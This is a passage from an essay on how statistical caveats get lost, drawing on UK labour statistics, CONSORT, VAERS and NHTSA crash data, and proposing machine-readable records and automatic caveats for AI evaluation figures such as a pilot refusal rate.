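The best-known use of the label concerns the Labour Force Survey, the main source of Britain's unemployment rate. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of experimental labour market statistics* (2023) put the survey's response rate at 14.6% in spring 2023, down from 21.0% a year earlier. A decade earlier it had been about 48%, according to Reuters' *UK regulator raises concerns about labour data quality*. That October the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey's estimates. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Flying blind* (2023), it replaced the usual detailed tables with adjusted headline figures and a caveat about increased uncertainty. The regulator thought the ONS should have explained the change better.

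ONS brought the survey's data back in February 2024 and labelled the figures "in development". They no longer had accreditation, which is the regulator's confirmation that statistics meet its code of practice.

The phrase described the problem poorly. It suggests a new product that is steadily improving, but this was an established survey that had deteriorated because people stopped answering it. The Office for National Statistics' *How to interpret official statistics in development* warns that such figures may have "a wider degree of uncertainty", which readers will probably take to mean that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. But the Resolution Foundation's *Official labour market data has ‘lost’ almost a million workers* estimated that the official figures had understated employment growth since 2019 by 930,000 people. Because that error was in one direction, a caveat about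 coverage would have been more useful than one about precision.

The label also left users unsure what they could do with the figures. In November 2024, the Welsh economy minister's statement *Understanding labour market estimates* (Evans, 2024) advised people not to rely on the survey alone for recent changes. The Welsh Government was still asking ONS for clear information on "what reliance can be placed on them".

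A reader can easily see the wrong label, too. The Office for National Statistics' *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), released in October, has the accredited statistics badge at the top, but it combines several sources, and its employment and unemployment rates come from the survey that lost its accreditation. Particle.news' *ONS Publishes December 2025 UK Labour Market Release* (2025) shows how this misleads later users of the release. It says the package "carries OSR accreditation", then lists several datasets in it as "in development".

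### How the label came off

The "in development" label is supposed to be temporary. In August 2026 ONS proposed removing it because responses had recovered to about their pre-pandemic level (McKeown and Woolford, *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, 2026). ONS did not ask for accreditation back, because it wants to save that effort for a replacement survey, which will probably take over in 2027, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul to 2027* (2026).

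The survey's figures would then be "official statistics", with neither a warning nor a seal of approval. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) had found in April that the sample was still too small for more detailed regional analysis, but a casual reader would probably take the end of the warning to mean the problems were over. ONS plans to keep publishing advice on the survey's quality, but people have to look it up.

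The regulator handled derived figures well. *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, the reply to ONS from the regulator's director general, cancelled the accreditation, which until then had only been suspended. It did the same for statistics that draw heavily on this survey or the related Annual Population Survey. The letter names 20 sets of statistics, 13 of them from seven other government bodies, on subjects as different as trade union membership and healthy life expectancy. Humpherson left regional household income accredited because the survey data are only a small part of it. The weighted method does roughly the same with Eurostat's flags, but here a person weighed the evidence and wrote to everyone affected, which is practical for 20 statistics but not for 32 million.

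### A label in the title

In medicine, Eldridge and colleagues published a 2016 extension of CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, to cover pilot and feasibility trials. Researchers who follow it identify the trial as a pilot or feasibility trial in the title, where readers are likely to see it. The label depends on the trial's purpose, not its size. Researchers apply it themselves, and journal editors can check the paper against the guideline's list.

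The extension also limits what the paper concludes. The researchers should report how they answered their feasibility questions, such as whether enough patients will join and stay, and say whether the full trial should go ahead, preferably by criteria they set in advance. They should not use the pilot to claim that the treatment works, because it is usually too small to test that. For the same reason, they should not claim that the treatment doesn't work, a restriction people forget more easily.

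A label in the title usually stays with a paper because citations and search results repeat the title. It is more likely to be lost when someone takes only the treatment effect, perhaps to pool it with results from other trials. Researchers can also follow the rule about titles but ignore the one about conclusions. Six years before the extension, a review by Arain and colleagues found that reports of pilot studies put too much emphasis on testing hypotheses, which a label in the title does not prevent.

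A developer could copy the idea by renaming the measure "pilot refusal rate" in every table and chart. People who quote the number are then likely to use that name.

### A notice before the search

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination from doctors, manufacturers and the public. Anyone can search the reports with an online tool from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but users must first accept a notice, which is the same for every search. The notice states that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or coincidental, and that the number of reports alone can't show how often vaccines cause a problem.

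Only the person who runs the search sees the notice. When that person posts a count on social media, readers see a number from a government database without the notice. Other websites republish the reports, so their visitors can search them without seeing the notice.

In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson used VAERS reports to tell viewers that more than 3,000 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. By then over 140 million Americans had received at least one dose. At the country's usual death rate of about 1% a year, more than 25,000 people in a group that size would die every week. Doctors also had to report any death after these vaccines, whatever the cause, so thousands of reports were to be expected even if the vaccines had killed nobody.

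Viewers needed that comparison more than they needed a warning. A notice that rules out a conclusion still leaves them with an alarming number and nothing to compare it with. For a count of harmful replies, the equivalent would be the number of conversations checked and the number the judge would wrongly flag if none of the replies were harmful.

### Crash counts without miles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or with driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. It warns on its web page that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, that one crash can have several reports, and that the counts are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has or how far they travel.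 The downloaded spreadsheets do not include those warnings.

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Some cars send data to their maker automatically after a crash, while other makers may hear nothing until a customer complains. Makers with better information therefore look worse because they report more of their crashes.

NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. The head of NHTSA urged caution, but many news reports led with Tesla's share of nearly 70%. The percentage is correct, but it isn't evidence about which cars are safer.

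| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 270 | 90 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 3 billion | 500 million |
| Reported crashes per billion miles | 90 | 180 |
| Share of crashes the maker hears about | 90% | 30% |
| Actual crashes per billion miles | 100 | 600 |

Maker A has three times as many reported crashes and a sixth of the true crash rate. NHTSA's spreadsheets contain only the first row.

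Some journalists have since divided the counts by the mileage that the companies announced. This is better than ranking raw counts, although crash risk per mile differs between motorways and city centres, and the counts for new services can be very small. If a company reports four crashes in 200,000 miles, its rate is one per 50,000 miles, but the 95% interval runs from one per 20,000 to one per 180,000. With so few crashes, two companies' rates would have to be very different for the figures to distinguish them.

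The reporting rules also changed when an amendment took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance if the only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in the counts after that month may therefore result from the new rules rather than any improvement in safety. SDMX has a code, B, for such a break in a series, but a newspaper's chart will not show the break unless the journalist marks it.

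AI developers would have the same problem if a regulator published raw counts of safety incidents. The developer that monitored its traffic most closely would appear to have the most dangerous chatbot, and it could most easily improve its position by monitoring less closely.

### Marking, restricting or withholding

Applied to the pilot's six refusals in 400 conversations, these systems would give readers very different things.

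| System | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| SDMX | Publish 1.5% with the code E, G or U |
| NCHS | Publish 1.5% without a mark, but withhold the count of six |
| UK official statistics | Publish 1.5% as "in development", with an account of the methods and a plan |
| CONSORT | Put "pilot" in the title and draw no conclusion about whether the safeguards work |
| VAERS | Let people look up the six refusals once they have accepted a notice |
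| NHTSA | List six refusals under the developer's name, without the 400 |

Withholding an imprecise figure is the best way to keep it from misleading readers, and Parker lists good reasons for doing so. Infographics and social media posts have no room for error bars, and a misread figure can damage trust in the agency. People can also calculate nearly all of NCHS's estimates from public files. But Parker notes that an imprecise figure can still be informative, and that data on small groups may never meet the usual standard even though someone has to make decisions about them.

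The argument about public files doesn't carry over to AI, because the conversations are private and nobody else can calculate a refusal rate that the developer withholds. Unlike a health agency, the developer also has an interest in the result, and would probably find more reasons to withhold a bad figure than a good one. A rule for withholding figures would have to be fixed before anyone saw the data, and someone outside the company would have to check that the developer followed it.

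Publishers can release a figure early if they mark it, and marking takes almost no effort. But a mark is easy to drop, as Eurostat's users do by default, and people may not understand what is wrong from a vague one like "in development". A machine-readable code is still useful, provided that a missing code means "unknown" and not "normal".

For a safety figure that the public has an interest in seeing early, restricting the claim is the best of the three approaches, as long as the restriction is part of the claim. CONSORT's title rule does this, but the VAERS notice doesn't. Putting the restriction in the claim fits the evidence from press releases, in which caution reached the news more often when it was in the headline or main claim. The pilot's result could read: "Pilot: an unchecked AI judge flagged 6 of 400 volunteers' conversations as refusals." A journalist can still shorten that,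 but only by rewriting it. The sentence also includes the 400, which NHTSA's approach would leave out.

Withholding some figures also makes sense. A developer with eight health conversations should not publish a refusal rate for health, and a regulator with uneven reports should not publish a league table. MLCommons did something similar when it released its trial results without the models' names. In each case the public still gets the main figure and loses a comparison that the data couldn't support.

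Small counts of severe harm should be published even when no reliable rate can be calculated. In April 2021 US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. Under NCHS's minimum of ten events, that count would not have been published. The agencies announced the six cases together with the number of doses given, more than 6.8 million, so people could see that the danger was serious but very rare.

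## Attaching caveats to AI evaluation figures automatically

Software can warn readers that a refusal rate is based on six conversations only if someone has recorded that number. Statistical offices can attach a status code to a value because they store such details with it. AI evaluators often don't record these details, or they keep them where no program can find them.

### What present records leave out

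*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Evaluation Cards is a website that gathers public results and shows what is missing from each. The audit grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each covering one model on one benchmark by one measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests the audit checked for only two settings, temperature and maximum reply length. For agentic tests it also checked for the run's plan and limits, which no entry included. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers none.

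The median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. Many of those fields come from a benchmark card, a description that an AI system compiles from papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. A benchmark with a thorough paper can therefore score 11% because nobody has made its card yet. An automatic caveat based on this score should read "no description on file" rather than "poorly documented".

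For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where different organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 groups. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, published scores for the model QwQ-32B ranged from 12% to 76%. Reuel and colleagues also give a disagreement rate of 7.2%, but that is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters, most of which apparently had no comparable scores. Anyone quoting either figure needs to state what it is a share of.

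The paper's own numbers also differ slightly between the abstract, which gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, and the main text, which gives 101,955 and 12. The difference is harmless, but a program that filled in both places from one record would have prevented it.

### Two views of one record

Evaluation Cards shows each record by default as a summary for officials and other non-specialists, and researchers can switch to a more detailed view. If nobody recorded the settings, the detailed view lists the missing fields, while the summary includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark's summary also has a fixed line for its main caveat and another for its intended use. Because both views use the same data, a correction appears in both. The people interviewed about the site were mostly positive, but the researchers recruited them through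 their own contacts and have not yet systematically tested whether readers understand it.

The site relies on linked records, such as a study plan registered in advance, to document pilot runs. Reuel and colleagues argue that few evaluators would bother if they had to fill in details they had never published, which is what happened with earlier forms and checklists. That is a reasonable worry, but the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark in the audit. Relying on linked records also leaves out too much for safety data, because a pilot is sometimes the only evidence available.

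The site doesn't say whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and on local law. It also gives no grades. Reuel and colleagues still worry that developers will present complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation. Leaving out the judgement is right for a general database, but it means that a person who knows what decision is at stake has to write any caveat about permitted use, and software can only keep that caveat attached to the score.

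### What existing formats can store

Evaluation Cards takes its results from the shared file format and public database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Croissant, a standard way to describe machine-learning datasets, inspired the format's design. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. None of the three standards (the file format, Croissant and STREAM) has a place for everything that should be recorded with a pilot refusal rate.

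| | Sample | Uncertainty | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | The dataset and the number of samples, but not whose conversations they are | Standard error, or an interval with its confidence level | No field |
| Croissant | Where a dataset came from | No place for the error in a rate computed from it | Uses and limits of the dataset, in an extension |
| STREAM | The number of test items and how the evaluator chose a subset | An interval or standard error, and the number of runs | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |

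Every Eval Ever records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and it keeps the date of the test separate from the date of the record. Evaluators can attach a second file with every prompt and reply, which would let an outsider recount the refusals. They can also add notes, so a developer could write "80 volunteers", but programs wouldn't be set up to look for it. Evaluators must also state whether a lower score is better, which nobody can answer for a refusal rate without knowing what the users asked for.

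STREAM is stricter about where the information goes. A developer gets credit only for details in the report itself, so details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper don't count. This is the opposite of leaving them to linked records, and it fits the evidence that caveats survive best when they are close to the claim. McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether anyone compared an AI judge with human graders, and how well they agreed. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a full score doesn't show that the test is sound or the model is safe.

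Reports that developers published shortly before STREAM came out fell well short of its checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two included. Seven of the 23 criteria that the study summarised went unmet in all three reports, including those for giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

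The o3 report also shows that an accurate description of a test can fail as a caveat. It described the virology questions as multiple choice with a single answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later used a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format had probably hidden o3's improvement over o1, and OpenAI's report didn't warn readers that it might.

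Some caveats cover a whole document. When the British and American government institutes tested o1 before its release in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. That caveat is honest, but it applies equally to every number in the report, so it doesn't help readers find the weak ones. OpenAI's 2026 warning that its simulated failure rates were "still experimental" was more useful because it appeared beside those rates.

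### A record for the 400-conversation pilot

The record below is an invented illustration, like the pilot it describes. It adds the fields that the existing formats lack.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| People sampled | 80 English-speaking volunteers, five conversations each |
| People of interest | All users of the chatbot |
| Dates | 2 to 8 March 2026 |
| Versions | Model 2.1, January content policy, judge 1.0 |
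| Unit | Conversation |
| Count | 6 refusals in 400 |
| 95% interval | 0.5% to 4.5%, assuming a within-user correlation of 0.3 |
| Human check of the judge | None |
| Permitted uses | Finding faults; planning a larger study |
| Uses ruled out | Comparing developers; counting refused users; changing the safeguards |
| Expiry | The next change to the model, policy or judge, or 8 June 2026 if that comes first |

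The developer's logging system could fill in the dates, versions, unit and count, and software could calculate the interval. Staff would then have six entries to fill in, which matters if forms put people off. The figure needs an expiry date even if the model never changes, because users' requests change. The three-month expiry period is a guess, and a developer that tracks its rates from week to week could choose a better one.

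Simple rules can then turn the entries into caveats.

| If the record contains | The software adds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten refusals | "Based on only 6 refusals." |
| Several conversations per user | The number of users, and an interval that allows for clustering |
| A sample narrower than the people of interest | "Only English-speaking volunteers took part. Nobody has measured how other users differ." |
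| No human check | "Nobody has checked the AI judge." |
| An expiry date that has passed, or a changed version | "This figure describes an older system." |
| An empty field | "Unknown" |

The last rule avoids a weakness of the statistical codes, where a missing mark usually means there is no problem. The limit of ten refusals comes from American health statistics and is somewhat arbitrary. With ten refusals in 400, and ignoring clustering, the upper end of the interval is still more than three times the lower end, so the disappearance of this caveat does not mean that the rate is precise.

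A reader would see one sentence:

"In a pilot with 80 English-speaking volunteers, an unchecked AI judge marked 6 of 400 conversations as refusals (1.5%; 95% interval 0.5% to 4.5%, which doesn't account for the judge's mistakes)."

A second sentence would give the uses: "Use this to find faults and plan a larger study, not to compare developers, count refused users or change the safeguards." The first sentence puts "pilot", "unchecked" and the count of six early so that they remain if someone cuts it short. The remark about the judge's mistakes is needed because readers would otherwise assume that the true rate almost certainly lies inside the interval, and with an unchecked judge it may not.

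Once people have measured the judge's error rates, the software can drop "unchecked" and replace the 1.5% with a corrected rate and interval. The caveats about the small count and the volunteers remain.

### How derived figures inherit caveats

A derived figure should keep all the caveats on its inputs unless the calculation removes the problem. Eurostat's methods assign a single flag to a total because a table has room for only one, but a record can store every caveat, and the software can filter them separately for display.

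Software can attach caveats automatically only if it can identify which figures went into a calculation. Matching figures by name afterwards is unreliable. In Reuel and colleagues' own check, their software identified 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. If caveats depended on that matching, many would end up on the wrong figure or on none. It is safer to give each figure an identifier when someone first records it, and to store the identifiers of the inputs with every figure computed from them.

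#### Averages

An average needs a record of how much of its weight comes from weak inputs. Suppose a developer combines the English pilot with well-measured rates for other languages, and English makes up half the traffic. Moving the English rate from the bottom of its interval to the top would raise the average by two percentage points. If English made up 1% of the traffic, the same move would raise the average by 0.04 points. Even an English refusal rate of 100% would add less than one point, so the pilot's caveats could safely move to the notes.

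Averages of averages can count the same result twice. Evaluation Cards tags the overall score of a group of benchmarks as a summary and leaves it out of later averages. The same tag would work for refusal rates.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) illustrates how easily people lose track of such marks when handling them by hand. It rates ten models on seven indicators, with a dagger on the 13 of the 70 values that Ulurmak and Kurban estimated. It then averages four of the indicators (two for resistance to attacks, one for privacy and one for resistance to flattering the user) into a "Core Safety" score. Three models' scores contain estimates.

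| Model | Estimated inputs | Core Safety | Dagger on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.548 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 of 4 | 0.498 | No |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.510 | No |

Ulurmak and Kurban explain that Grok 4's score has a dagger because it contains estimated inputs. By that rule, the other two scores should have one too. A program that copied the mark from inputs to averages would have marked all three.

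The omission affects the results. On average, the four models that users can reach only through their developer score 0.112 higher on Core Safety than the six whose weights anyone can download. Leaving out the score with a dagger widens the gap to 0.155, while leaving out all three scores that contain estimates gives 0.125. A reader who relied on the daggers would therefore get the largest gap of the three. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the comparison depends heavily on Grok 4 and present it as an illustration. A note such as "2 of 4 inputs estimated" would be better than a dagger because it would also distinguish a score that is half estimated from one that is entirely estimated.

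#### Differences

Software should subtract one rate from another only if both have the same unit, the same definition of a refusal and the same kind of sample. That check would have blocked Anthropic's "87% drop", which compared an increase in refused conversations with a share of flagged queries. If the rates are for different models, people must also have checked the judge's results for each model.

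A difference between two rates is more uncertain than either rate. If a second pilot of the same size finds two refusals instead of six, the drop is one percentage point. Allowing for clustering, the simple formula gives an interval from a fall of about 3.0 points to a rise of about 1.0. Because the interval includes zero, the software should write "no clear change" instead of saying that refusals "fell".

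Some caveats matter less when the figure is a difference between two measurements. If the judge wrongly flags the same share of ordinary replies before and after a change, most of that error cancels. The caveat about volunteers still applies, because a change that helps them may do nothing for people who ask about more sensitive subjects.

#### Headcounts

Estimating the number of people affected requires a rate per person, but the pilot's 1.5% is a rate per conversation. Each of the 80 volunteers had five conversations, so the six refusals must have involved between two and six volunteers, or 2.5% to 7.5% of the 80. For 2 million similar users with five conversations each, that would be 50,000 to 150,000 people, before any allowance for sampling error or the judge's mistakes. Multiplying 1.5% by 2 million users gives 30,000, which is below that whole range.

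The software should not produce a headcount until the record includes how many users had at least one refusal. The developer can count these users from its logs. The software must also state the period the headcount covers, because more people get a refusal in a month than in a week.

#### Rankings

A caveat on any entry applies to the whole ranking, because moving one model can change the places of others. Software should rank one model above another only if the interval for their difference excludes zero, and otherwise show a tie. With five conversations per user and the same correlation, three chatbots with 2, 6 and 9 refusals in 400 conversations each would all tie.

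Long rankings need a stricter test because they involve many comparisons. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, so even if all ten had the same true rate, about two pairs would look different at the usual 5% level. Even a correct order wouldn't show which chatbot is best, since a low refusal rate may come from answering more harmful requests. The rule about permitted uses should therefore come first, and a figure whose record rules out comparing developers shouldn't enter a ranking.

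### Who may remove a caveat

Adding a caveat should be easier than removing one, because the people who publish a figure often have the strongest reason to remove its caveats. Removal should require new evidence, so a press officer should not be able to delete a warning just because it is awkward. The kind of evidence needed depends on the caveat.

| Caveat | Who may remove it | Evidence needed |
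|---|---|---|
| Too few refusals | The software | A larger count |
| Unrepresentative sample | The measurement team | A new sample, or a comparison with full traffic |
| Unchecked judge | Someone who didn't build the judge | Human labels for a random set of conversations, with the error rates |
| Limits on use | The named person who set them, plus an outside reviewer for public claims | Data that meet the needs of the new use |
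| Expired figure | Nobody | The developer has to measure again |

In the database behind Every Eval Ever, nobody can edit a result once the maintainers have accepted it. A correction becomes a new record, and the old record stays in place with a pointer to the new one. Maintainers can also mark a record as disputed, or as retracted with a reason. Batzner and colleagues keep old records so that earlier analyses can be repeated, but this also lets anyone see what a caveat said, who removed it and why. The scheme was untested when they described it, because no dispute had come up.

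Such pointers would also let corrections reach derived figures. When Britain's statistics regulator cancelled the accreditation of the Labour Force Survey, its director general had to write to the producers of other affected statistics. If every input had an identifier, software could find all the averages and rankings that used a withdrawn refusal rate and mark them the same day. It could also mark a chart embedded in a newspaper article, though not the article's text.

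The software cannot check whether the entries are true. A developer could record a human check that was careless or never happened, and outsiders can't repeat the check without the conversations. STREAM offers a partial solution for sensitive details, which is for the developer to show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, that confirms them in the report. A similar confirmation would make sense for the judge's error rates, at least where a developer uses the figure to defend a decision.

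### Objections

People stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. In the Evaluation Cards audit, entries with a gap in their basic settings were about 28 times as common as entries without one, so a warning about such gaps hardly helps readers tell one result from another. Automation could make this worse, because adding another caveat takes no effort.

The best way to stop readers skipping automatic caveats is to display only the one or two that could change their decision and keep the full list in the record. For the pilot, the caveat that the judge is unchecked should come first, since plausible error rates for the judge cut the estimate from 1.5% to 0.6%. Each caveat should also give facts specific to its figure. "Based on 6 refusals" is harder to skip than "results may be uncertain", and in experiments on news stories, a caveat that named the problem lowered readers' confidence more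 than a general one. McCaslin and colleagues took a similar approach to empty compliance, replacing vague prompts about how a test was developed with questions such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answers. These changes make skipping less likely but don't prevent it, and nobody has yet tested how readers respond to automatic caveats after seeing hundreds of them.

Caveats can also protect the developer that writes them. A company with a bad refusal rate would benefit from a notice against comparing that rate with other companies' rates. It could cite the notice to dismiss any critic who made the comparison, and later claim that it had disclosed everything. I would not trust a system in which the developer alone decides which uses of its figures are acceptable.

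The limits should bind the developer as well as its critics. If the record rules out comparisons, the company can't advertise that its chatbot refuses less than a rival's or less than last year's. Each limit should also come with its reason and the evidence that would lift it, such as "no comparisons until people have checked the judge on both models". If the same limit is still there a year later, critics can fairly ask why the company never did the check. No limit should stop anyone from criticising a single harmful reply or wrongful refusal, because one confirmed case needs no sampling frame. A public list of missing fields also gives critics evidence, such as the audit's finding that developers had filled in none of the basic settings in the paired cases.

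Fixed thresholds will miss unusual flaws and raise false alarms. Evaluation Cards flags two scores as inconsistent if they differ by more than 5% of the scale, whatever the sample size. On a scale from 0% to 100%, refusal rates of 0.5% and 4.5% would pass as consistent, although one is nine times the other. If two testers each drew 100 random questions for a model that answers half of them correctly on average, their scores would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time by chance. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling error and suggest setting different thresholds for different measures.

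A proper statistical test would fix both of those examples, but no threshold would have caught the curly apostrophe that hid 20 refusals in one study, or the easier format of o3's virology test. Rules can only catch flaws that somebody has already thought of. They are best treated as a minimum, and the record also needs a space for caveats written by people and a way for outsiders to mark a figure as disputed. When someone finds a new kind of flaw, the maintainers can add a rule and run it on all the old records, which no human reviewer would have time to do. If the rules find nothing, the record should read "automatic checks found no problem" rather than "no caveats", because the rules may have missed something.

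Finally, a screenshot of a figure loses the metadata, and typing "1.5%" into a post loses the picture too. This is the hardest objection to answer, because much of the audience for a famous figure sees it as a screenshot or a retyped number.

Developers can put the most important facts inside the chart image. A label that reads "pilot, unchecked: 6 of 400" takes up little more room than "1.5%", and cropping it out would leave a bar with no value. The chart can also carry a short web address for the record, so that a journalist or an AI tool with only the screenshot can look up the current caveats, including any added since the screenshot was taken. Copying a number from the developer's page could copy the whole sentence by default. People who want the bare number can still remove the caveat, but a hurried reporter would get it automatically instead of having to look for it, as they do now.
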